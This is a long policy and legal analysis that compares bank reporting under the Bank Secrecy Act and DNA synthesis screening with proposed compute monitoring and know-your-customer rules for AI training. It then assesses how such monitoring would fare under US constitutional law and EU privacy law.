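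A study for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated that fighting financial crime costs financial institutions in the United States and Canada $61 billion a year. GAO, which has no commercial interest in the result, examined a small group of banks. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* reports that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest in 2018, and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Similar rules for computing could likewise cost small providers proportionately more than Amazon or Microsoft.

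### Harm to lawful customers

The main privacy objection is that the government collects information in bulk about people it has no reason to suspect. Officials from the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that cash reports largely reflect lawful activity. Officials can search the database without a warrant, based on Supreme Court decisions about bank records. According to FinCEN, 464 federal, state and local agencies can use its search tool. In 2023, nine federal agencies could also download the data. These agencies have to keep their own logs, but GAO found that FinCEN does not track what they do with the data.

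People with access can also leak the reports. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and an international group of journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports, known as the FinCEN Files. A FinCEN official went to prison for giving reports to a BuzzFeed journalist. The stories showed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they suspected, which the public had good reason to know. But the leak also exposed people whom banks had only suspected and who had never had a chance to reply.

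A third harm comes from the banks' incentives. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, while a bank that turns away an honest customer loses only that customer's business, so closing an account is often cheaper than keeping it. In a 2018 survey, Congress's auditors estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those accounts drew extra scrutiny. Because a bank can't reveal that it has reported someone, a customer who loses an account may never learn why.

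Compute providers that faced large fines for misidentifying a foreign customer would have the same reason to stop serving small foreign customers.

Enforcing the law against structuring has hurt lawful businesses. The IRS used to seize bank accounts because their owners had made repeated deposits just under $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that the money had come from legal sources in 91% of them. Some of the owners ran small cash businesses. The IRS had changed its policy in 2014, and in 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money that came from crime or that someone was using to hide another crime.

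A ban on splitting work between compute providers to stay below a threshold would create a similar problem, because companies also use two providers to get a better price or to guard against failures. Officials would have to judge motives to tell who was evading the rule. They would also have to combine records from different providers, which might lead providers to identify customers well below the threshold, as banks do from $500.

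### A limit from 1972

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 limit for inflation. GAO calculated that the same purchasing power would have required $72,880 in 2023. If prices have risen by about 3% a year since, the figure for 2026 is:

$72,880 × 1.03³ ≈ $79,600

A reporting rule that originally covered very large cash transactions now covers the cash purchase of a used car. GAO found that adjusting the reporting threshold for inflation would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

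As early as 1994, GAO's *Money Laundering* concluded that the number of reports could fall substantially without jeopardising law enforcement, and said that having so many made analysis slow and expensive. Congress later ordered the Treasury to review the reporting threshold by January 2022, but FinCEN had not finished the review more than two years after that deadline.

Compute thresholds could become outdated much faster than the $10,000 limit, which has lost seven-eighths of its value in 54 years. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, the price of a 10^25 FLOP training run would fall by seven-eighths in seven and a half years. Egan and Heim want regular revisions, but the banking case suggests that the law should make the threshold expire on a set date unless officials renew it. An agency that only has to review the threshold can leave it unchanged for decades.

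### What investigators say in reply

Law enforcement agencies object to judging the reports by how many they open, because they use the database mainly to look up people they are already investigating and can't know in advance whose records they will need. Most agencies GAO interviewed also said that the $10,000 rule changes how criminals behave. Those who split their deposits to avoid a cash report, which is called structuring, risk a suspicious activity report instead. Financial institutions flagged structuring more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023.

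The agencies gave GAO several examples of how cash reports help investigators. The reports helped detect a business owner who was defrauding a government benefits programme, and in tax cases they have helped identify shops that may be declaring less cash than they take. A cash report can also identify the person who brought in the cash, when bank records may show only the name of a business.

Suspicious activity reports can also reveal patterns that no single bank could see. FinCEN used them to trace about $9 billion in possible Iranian "shadow banking" in 2024, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. Financial intelligence can also help victims directly. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN and its foreign partners froze $182.2 million of stolen money and returned $95.5 million of it.

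The IRS offers the broadest statistics. In the cases its criminal investigators recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2023 to 2025, 88.6% of the main subjects had at least one bank report on file. These cases had a 98% conviction rate and led to an average of $799 million in seizures. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* quotes Guy Ficco, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, as saying the data is "often the first signal that something isn’t right".

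But a report on file may have contributed nothing to the case. Tax investigators often look into people who handle a lot of cash, whose transactions generate reports whether or not they are criminals. The 11.7% of investigations that began with a report is a better measure of how often reports prompt investigations, though it leaves out cases in which a report supplied important evidence later.

Investigators have good reason to want suspicious activity reports, but much weaker reason to want as many cash reports as they now get. According to an earlier GAO study, doubling the dollar limits for both kinds of report would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. Law enforcement agencies feared that even doubling the limits would harm investigations. Since reports based on suspicion lead to more cases than reports based on the size of a transaction,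 Congress could raise the limit for cash reports without changing the one for suspicious activity reports.

Even suspicion can be a loose standard. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarises a FinCEN analysis of reports on possible human smuggling. In 59% of their reports, money-transfer and similar businesses said they filed partly because they could not verify the relationship between the sender and the recipient. Another common sign was a transfer along a known migration route. Both signs would fit a smuggler's payment or a worker in Texas sending money to a cousin in Honduras.

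### Looser for banks, tighter at the border

Since 2025 the Trump administration has relaxed or dropped many reporting duties while adding others for particular places and groups.

Banks have gained the most from recent efforts to ease the rules. Since February 2026 they no longer have to re-identify a company's owners each time it opens another account. In April, FinCEN proposed judging banks' compliance programmes by their effectiveness and directing effort towards riskier customers, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering higher dollar thresholds for both main kinds of report and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

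A bill in Congress would raise the cash limit to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 in January, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, the new limit would still be less than half of what the old one was worth in 1972.

FinCEN has also abandoned plans to collect more information. In October 2026 it withdrew two proposals on cryptocurrency, one of which would have made banks identify private individuals who were not customers but dealt with customers. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026) interprets the withdrawals as a sign that the administration accepts financial privacy as a legitimate interest. In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to make institutions keep records of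 some international transfers of $250 or more, leaving the threshold at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

The rules have become much stricter near the Mexican border. FinCEN can issue temporary orders for particular areas, and since 2025 it has repeatedly told money-transfer, cheque-cashing and similar businesses along the border to report small cash transactions. The current order covers parts of Texas and New Mexico until March 2027 and requires reports from $1,000 (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026). The previous order also covered areas in Arizona and California, but exempted businesses that had won court injunctions (Mondaq, *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order*, 2026).

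A FinCEN order for two counties in Minnesota is a closer parallel for computing. From February to August 2026, banks and money transmitters there had to report international transfers of $3,000 or more, to help combat fraud against child nutrition programmes. National Law Review's *FinCEN Order on Suspected Minnesota Fraud Takes Effect* (2026) points out that they did not have to gather anything new, because an existing rule made them keep the information. FinCEN turned a duty to keep records into a duty to report them, with about a month's notice. If a law made compute providers keep customer records, the government could later order them to hand those records over in the same way, unless the law required new legislation or a court order first.

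In November, FinCEN proposed a rule affirming that banks may ask the owners of corporate customers about their immigration status and permission to work. The rule would also stop owners from identifying themselves with the taxpayer number that the IRS gives to people who can't get a Social Security number. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns that future officials may scrutinise why banks asked these questions and whether the banks helped immigration enforcement. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

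### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence as a string of letters. Researchers use the DNA to develop drugs and study diseases, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an industry executive, describes how responsible companies check orders. They screen their customers and compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, the company looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

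For most of the gene synthesis industry's history, screening was voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common procedure, but a company that skips screening saves money and may win the order. Gammack therefore wants Congress to require it.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. The policy applies only to recipients of federal money for life-science research, and requires them to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. The policy takes full effect in October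 2027, and an institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years if one of its researchers violates it.

The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Except for limited offline use, new machines will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. California may require 3D printers to block guns in a similar way, though DNA printers have a much narrower range of uses than plastic printers.

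Private laboratories and companies that take no federal money can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend the screening requirement to the whole American market. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). But American buyers could still go abroad, since China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

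Biosecurity experts mostly complain that the policy does too little. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports several of their reactions. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that somebody could order fragments shorter than 50 base pairs from different suppliers and join them, which is the DNA equivalent of structuring. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rule leaves out machines already in use and other ways of altering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to carry out its role.

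### Why DNA screening draws fewer complaints

DNA screening is very intrusive by the five levels of information used earlier, because the company examines the content of every order. But the company has to know the sequence to make the DNA anyway. A cloud provider can run a customer's program without reading it, so inspecting the program would give the provider new information. DNA orders also usually concern a laboratory's research, whereas bank records can show where people shop, which doctor they pay and what causes they support.

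*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum behind gene synthesis screening partly to companies that want binding rules and partly to agreement between Republicans and Democrats. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that called screening one of the least restrictive biosecurity measures available, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The AI companies had little to lose, since DNA companies would bear most of the cost. Hosting companies, by contrast, opposed the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to apply know-your-customer rules to cloud customers.

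There are reasons to object to gene synthesis screening even though few people have complained. Under the new policy, suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, whereas the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers keep theirs for two years after an account closes. The screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. An unpublished drug design can be worth a great deal, and a scientist who works on vaccines for dangerous viruses will probably have orders flagged more often than most customers.

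Dangerous orders are also becoming harder to recognize. A match with smallpox is an obvious reason to question a customer, but AI can help redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function without resembling anything on the list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that a federal standard would start to cover such sequences on 13 October, although officials had not issued the promised guidance. NIST must now decide which sequences the standard covers. If companies have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, they will probably raise more false alarms and question more innocent customers.

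### Banks, DNA and compute

| | Banks | DNA suppliers | Compute: largest customers only | Compute: the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the business checks | Almost every adult | Laboratories and companies that order DNA | Probably a few dozen companies at most | In practice, anyone who rents a server |
| What triggers a report | Cash above $10,000, or suspicion | A sequence linked to danger | Use above the threshold and a high-risk profile | A foreign customer training a model that might help cyberattacks |
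| How clearly it signals danger | Poorly for cash, better for suspicion | Well for known pathogens, less well for new designs | Poorly | Poorly |
| Who reads the reports | Hundreds of agencies | Federal authorities such as the FBI | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |

A compute threshold resembles the cash report more than the DNA check because it measures size, and a large training run is no more evidence of wrongdoing than a large cash deposit. Banks have so many customers that reporting on this weak signal produces millions of reports that nobody reads. A scheme limited to the largest AI developers would rely on an equally weak signal, but it would cover so few companies that officials could read every report and ask about the model itself.

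The 2024 proposal would have had both the weak signal and a very large number of customers. Its identity checks are closer to those banks carry out when someone opens an account, and banks' experience gives little reason to expect that the checks would catch enough hackers to justify checking everyone. Banks at least handle the money that investigators want to trace, whereas a server rented with a stolen identity leaves a record of the wrong person.

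DNA suppliers have better evidence of danger than banks or compute providers do, because they can compare an order with a list of sequences known to be dangerous. No such list exists for AI training runs, so officials would do better to base any suspicion on tests of the model than on its size.

It is easier to control who sees the reports than how informative they are. Banking data became a general resource for investigators, and hundreds of agencies can search it. A compute law could give access only to the office that oversees AI developers and require a court order for anyone else. This would hinder other investigators very little, because only a few dozen customers would be on file and investigators would already know which companies to ask.

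## Would compulsory monitoring survive in court?

American officials don't need a warrant to search the reports that banks file, because the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that customers cannot reasonably expect their bank records to stay private. Whether the same is true of records about computing depends on how broadly that decision still applies, and the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has made that less certain. No court seems to have ruled on a law that makes companies monitor computing, so predictions depend on cases about banks, telephones and child abuse images.

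Those cases suggest that a duty to report who rents large amounts of computing would probably survive in US courts. A duty to search customers' data, or to build a way round their encryption, would be much harder to defend. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, reaches roughly this conclusion. Customers would rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and compute providers would rely on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, including the freedom not to speak. Lu's conclusion is mostly convincing, but the argument about speech is weaker than the argument about searches.

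### Searching on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment binds the government, not private companies. If Google searches its customers' files for its own reasons and tells the police what it finds, the Amendment does not apply to Google's search. It does apply if Google searches as the government's agent.

Courts have mostly drawn this line in cases about child abuse images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the 1976 bank case of the same name, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether Google acted as the government's agent when it compared customers' files with the hashes of known images. Federal law requires online services to report abuse images they discover, but no law required Google to look for them. The court therefore held that Google was not the government's agent, and it contrasted this situation with a law that would compel or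 encourage companies to scan.

The appeals courts use different tests. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled the search, and whether the company cooperated with the government, and a yes to any of these is enough. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits consider whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Companies have found it easy to show a purpose of their own. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning.

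In Lu's view, the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule would not have made providers government agents, because it would have required them to report training runs they knew about but not required them to search for any. A law that ordered them to inspect training data probably would. Amazon and Google forbid illegal and harmful uses in their terms, so they could say they were enforcing their own rules. But there is no public sign that the leading providers inspect the models their customers train, and a provider could hardly claim an independent reason for inspections it began only when a law required them.

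Even then, the inspections might be lawful. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests railways gave their staff under federal rules were government searches. It allowed the tests without a warrant because their purpose was to prevent accidents rather than to gather evidence for prosecutions. A government defending AI monitoring would surely cite *Skinner*, and its case would be stronger if the law kept the results from the police.

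When a company searches for its own reasons, officials may repeat its search but may not go further without a warrant. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits ruled that investigators had gone too far by opening files or emails that software had flagged but nobody at the company had looked at. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits allowed investigators to open flagged files. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Google's matching was reliable enough that investigators learned nothing new by opening the files.

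A workload classifier could not meet that standard. A hash match shows that a file is a copy of a known image, whereas a classifier shows only that a job resembles AI training. In the earlier example of a million jobs, fewer than one in a hundred of the classifier's alarms was correct. An official who opened a customer's data because of such an alarm would learn much that the provider had not known, and so would probably need a warrant even in the Sixth Circuit.

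### Does encryption count as a lock?

Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mainly asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that a person really had and that society accepts as reasonable. Someone who encrypts data expects privacy. Lu argues the expectation is also reasonable, because encrypting a file is like locking a briefcase. A federal court in Texas compared encrypted files to objects in opaque containers. A court in New York counted passwords and encryption in favour of a laptop's user, though the user lost on other grounds.

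Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy. In his view, the Fourth Amendment limits the government's access to a message, not its efforts to understand one it already has. Investigators who lawfully obtain a letter in a foreign language may translate it, and Kerr thinks breaking a code is no different. Critics reply that a good encryption key, unlike a foreign language, can't be learned or guessed. Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since paid much more attention to what technology can reveal. The Court held in 2001 that pointing a thermal camera at a house was a search, and in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to look through an arrested person's phone.

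The disagreement matters less for compute monitoring because Kerr's argument applies to scrambled data the government already lawfully holds. With confidential computing, neither the government nor the provider has a readable copy. A law ordering the provider to break into the protected part of the chip would give the government new access, and Kerr agrees that the Amendment limits access.

Customers also have a good claim to privacy in unencrypted content. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails stored with an internet provider, even if the provider's terms of service allow it to access those emails.

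A government might try to avoid the problem by having providers write consent to searches into their terms. Courts disagree about whether that works. A federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had agreed to scanning by accepting the company's terms. A federal court in New York held that consent depends on how clearly the terms tell customers that the company will help the police. According to Lu, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all tell cloud customers that they keep control of their data, and none says it will monitor content for law enforcement. If a law made every provider add such a clause, customers could not rent computing without accepting it, and their consent would be hard to call voluntary.

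### Records that a business already has

The case against monitoring is much weaker when the government wants only the provider's business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators had obtained a customer's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had voluntarily given this information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on, a principle known as the third-party doctrine. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied this doctrine to the numbers a person dials, which the telephone company records for its own purposes, but not to the conversation.

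Lower courts have extended the doctrine to IP addresses and to the sender and recipient of an email. Lu expects them to do the same for the amount of computing a customer buys and the provider's usage logs.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first major exception. Mobile phone companies keep records of which masts a customer's phone connects to, and the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed too much about a person's life and that nobody can realistically live without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow, and lower courts often applied it narrowly. Arnold & Porter's *Still "Penned" In* (2021) describes how the Seventh Circuit refused to extend it to a suspect's IP-address records.

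That court contrasted mast records, which a phone creates whenever it is on, with IP-address records, which a user creates by choosing to go online. The contrast counts against cloud customers, who rent large numbers of chips deliberately. Lu draws the opposite lesson, arguing that a customer who actively chooses encryption shows a stronger wish for privacy. That is a good argument for protecting the encrypted data, but it does not extend to billing records.

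### What *Chatrie* changed

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but the robber had seemed to be talking on a phone, so they got a warrant requiring Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded a user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

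On 29 June 2026, five justices of the Supreme Court held that obtaining these records was a search. A sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but reasoned that the records were Chatrie's property. Gorsuch also cited *Skinner* and treated Google's search of its database as a government search, because the police had compelled it.

The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. The majority rejected both arguments, reasoning that protection does not depend on how much the police obtain and that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something. After *Chatrie*, courts will find it harder to rely on the Seventh Circuit's distinction between active and passive users.

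But the justices left the bank case and *Smith* in place. They declined to apply those cases because location records are far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and because users do not "share" location records in the ordinary sense of wanting a company to see or use them. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) turns these reasons into a two-part test, under which a court would ask how sensitive the data is and whether the customer handed it over so that the company could use it.

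A monthly total of chip-hours does badly on both parts. It reveals little about anyone's private life, and the customer wants the provider to have it because neither could check the bill without it. The bank case therefore probably still applies.

Log-in records are a harder case because the IP addresses in them could trace someone's movements over time. The 2024 proposal would have made providers keep these records for foreign customers. Google used IP addresses as one source for Location History. IP addresses are usually much less precise than a phone's position, and the *Chatrie* ruling covers only phones, so courts might not extend it to log-in records. But bulk access to these records without a warrant is now one of the legally riskier parts of any know-your-customer rule.

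Lawyers disagree about how far the decision will reach. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove expects the third-party doctrine to shrink until it rarely applies (TeachPrivacy, 2026). NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, also believes that the ruling covers other types of data. Orin Kerr had supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), arguing that the police had probably not searched Chatrie's papers. He called the opinion surprising and expansive in *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* (Stanford Law School).

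Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that bank records, Amazon purchases and Google searches still fall under the old doctrine, but he doubted that the limits on the new ruling would last. Of these examples, a record of rented chips is most like an Amazon purchase. If courts later protect people's shopping histories, they may also protect the records of individuals who rent small amounts of computing.

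The decision also strengthens the claim to privacy in content. The majority wrote that people reasonably regard their emails, documents and photographs as their own, even on Google's servers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Chatrie the Shrinking Third Party Doctrine* (2026) points out that this reasoning matters to any business that holds customer data. The outcome did not depend on emails or documents, so the majority's remark about them does not bind lower courts, but those courts will probably follow it. A company has at least as much reason to regard its training data and model weights as its own as a person has with personal photographs.

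### Can a judge approve a search of everyone?

A warrant must rest on probable cause and describe in detail what officers may search. The Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* met both requirements.

Judge King (2024), writing for the Fifth Circuit, held that geofence warrants, which search location records when police have no suspect, are unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the court objected to the first step, in which Google had to search all 592 million accounts with Location History to find the few that matched. On that reasoning, no judge could approve an order to search every cloud customer's files for a dangerous model.

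Colorado's Supreme Court was more permissive in a case about people who had searched Google for the address of a house before an arson attack. It held that precise search terms could make a search of even a vast database reasonable. An order to find every customer whose files contain a particular stolen model might pass that test, but an order to find "dangerous" models would not be precise enough.

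The argument continues in other cases. Yona (2026) reports in *Feds Swing for (Geo)Fences With Fifth Circuit Appeal for Tower Dump Data* that the Justice Department appealed in September after two judges refused to authorise warrants for records of all the phones that connected to particular mobile masts.

### Regulators, companies and foreigners

Regulators would do most compute monitoring, and they often do not need the kind of warrant that police do. Alito's dissent cites a 1987 decision that allowed inspections of vehicle scrapyards without a warrant because the state regulated the industry so closely. The government might make the same argument about AI. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries (alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and scrapyards) and refused to add hotels.

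In *Patel*, the Court struck down a Los Angeles requirement that hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It did not question the duty to keep a register. Congress could therefore probably require compute providers to keep customer records and produce them on request, if it let them challenge a request before complying.

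Automatic reports have an even closer precedent in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Court upheld the rule that banks must report large cash transactions. A report of a very large computing purchase looks much the same. The Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may give the government, could still be an obstacle until Congress changed it.

The customers most likely to cross a high compute threshold are companies, which also have the weakest claims against monitoring. They have Fourth Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court said in 1950 that they cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. It let agencies demand corporate records if the request was within their powers, reasonably specific and relevant. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect people from having the government reconstruct their friendships, beliefs and medical visits, and a record of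 a company's 10,000-chip cluster reveals none of these.

Foreigners may have no claim. In 1990 the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from searches by American agents, and in 2020 it held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The November 2026 export rule mainly affects foreign data centres and customers outside the United States. A foreigner who rents a server in Virginia has a better argument because the data is in the United States, but the 1990 decision did not settle that question.

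### Facts and opinions

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. The most relevant case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), concerned a lawyer whose advertisement promised clients that they would pay no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the advertisement to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under the test that courts have developed from the case, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is neither unjustified nor too burdensome.

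If a disclosure does not qualify, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government then has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.

Lu thinks reports of names, payment details and chip-hours would pass the *Zauderer* test, because they are facts that providers already record. The 2024 proposal required providers to report that a model has "potential capabilities" for cyberattacks. Such a report might not pass, because it would be the provider's judgement rather than a plain fact.

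*Zauderer* was about what a business tells the public, so it is not a perfect fit for reports to the government. Companies routinely file tax returns and accident reports, and courts seldom treat these as a question of free speech. A court might therefore be even more lenient with reports of chip-hours than Lu expects.

A more recent case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), supports the distinction between fact and opinion. The Ninth Circuit ruled against a California requirement that online companies write reports, available to the state, on how their services might harm children. The court objected that the law made companies give opinions on a contested subject. But those opinions largely concerned what children might read and watch, which is itself speech. A model's ability to break into computers is a more technical matter, and listed companies already have to tell investors which risks they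 think they face.

A legislature could avoid most of the uncertainty by requiring reports of measurable quantities, such as chip-hours or the score on a specified test.

### Is a decryption tool speech?

If a provider cannot read its customers' data, someone must write software to access that data before the provider can report on it. Lu argues that forcing the provider to write that software would be compelled speech.

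Apple made a similar argument in 2016. The FBI wanted to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, and a judge ordered Apple to write software that would bypass the phone's security. Apple asked the court to withdraw the order, arguing in part that writing code is speech. The FBI then got into the phone another way, so no court settled the question.

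The idea that code is speech comes from the 1990s dispute over encryption exports. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to publish encryption programs without an export licence. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held in Bernstein's case that programmers can use code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations, but withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, and that decision still stands.

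Both men wanted other people to read their code. A decryption tool, by contrast, is meant to make a machine do something, and people outside the company may never read it. Many courts distinguish expressive code from functional code for this reason. Some scholars conclude that an order to build a backdoor raises no First Amendment problem if the code is purely functional.

Lu replies that encryption also expresses a company's views on privacy. Microsoft tells the public that it puts no backdoors in its products, so an order to build one would force it to act against its stated beliefs. Lu would apply strict scrutiny and expects an order for a general backdoor to fail that test, because the backdoor would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous models. The developers of those models could still hide them by adding their own encryption or dividing the work into smaller jobs.

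This is the least convincing part of Lu's argument. If a company's advertising could turn its engineering into speech, a carmaker that advertised fast cars could object to a compulsory speed limiter on free-speech grounds. The firmware that answers a location check would also count as speech whenever a chipmaker had promised its customers privacy. Since 1994, federal law has required American telephone companies to design their networks so that the police can carry out wiretaps.

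Microsoft would also remain free to tell customers what the government had made it do, unless the law required secrecy. That secrecy requirement would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the backdoor itself, because it would directly restrict what the company could say. Customers have a stronger case against the backdoor than Microsoft does, under the Fourth Amendment.

### The five levels in court

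A requirement to identify customers is fairly safe if it covers only large ones. Their names, owners and payment details are ordinary business records under the bank case, and they count as facts under *Zauderer*. A rule covering everyone who rents a server would be more vulnerable, because some of those people publish anonymously. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made every charity give the state the names of its major donors. California had collected the names in bulk and hardly used them in investigations. Anonymous publishers could make the same complaint about identity checks that applied even to free trials, although the provider would normally keep their names rather than give them to the government.

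Quantity is the safest level. A provider already counts chip-hours, needs no new search to report them and expresses no opinion when it does.

Monitoring the location of chips in data centres would survive a challenge based on *Chatrie*. That ruling protects records of where a person goes, and the location of a chip in a rack doesn't reveal anyone's movements. But if the government required graphics cards in homes to report their location, it would probably need a warrant to read the reports. The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that it had once held that tracking even a simple radio beeper inside a private home was a search, because the signal could reveal whether an object was there. The version of the Chip Security Act that excludes gaming cards avoids this problem.

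It is uncertain whether courts would let the government require providers to report the type of workload. A report based on power and network readings that the provider already collects should usually be lawful. A duty to install new sensors or run a classifier on every customer looks more like a search on the government's behalf, and its legality might depend on how much detail the sensors record. A sensor precise enough to reconstruct users' text would in effect be collecting content. The First Amendment should allow the government to require a provider to report that a job has the power pattern of a training run, but requiring it to report that the job is dangerous is open to Lu's objection.

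Compulsory monitoring is most likely to fail in court if it examines content. Inspecting customers' data without a warrant would probably be unconstitutional unless a court accepted a safety exception like the one in *Skinner*. Hardware that returns only a yes or a no has a better chance. The Supreme Court has held that a sniff by a drug-detection dog during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only the presence of something illegal. A check for one stolen model might be treated the same way. A check for whether a training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP would fit that reasoning less well, because large training runs are legal.

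### European law

European courts are stricter about the mere keeping of records. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep data on everyone's communications for six months to two years. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In 2016 the Court held that member states could not impose general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime.

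The Court applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data. A law that limits these rights must leave their essence intact and be proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary, and does enough good to outweigh the intrusion. The Court treats forcing a company to keep data about people as an interference with those people's rights, even if no official ever looks at the data. American courts have mostly been concerned with the point at which the government obtains the data.

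The Court has since allowed several exceptions. In 2020 it accepted general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious and real threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. It also accepted targeted retention to fight serious crime, and general retention of basic identity details. In 2024 it let France use retained IP addresses to identify people suspected of copyright infringement, with safeguards against officials building a detailed picture of a person's life.

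These rulings concern communications companies, so they apply to compute providers only by analogy. They suggest that the EU could require a register of customers' names, but would struggle to justify requiring two years of log-in records for everyone who rents a server. The AI Act's reporting duties should easily survive a challenge, because they fall on a small number of developers and mostly concern models rather than people.

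Companies have weaker privacy claims than individuals in Europe too. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that a company can invoke the protection of personal data in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights only if its name identifies an individual. Foreigners have stronger claims in Europe than in the United States, because the Charter gives privacy rights to "everyone", not only to citizens.

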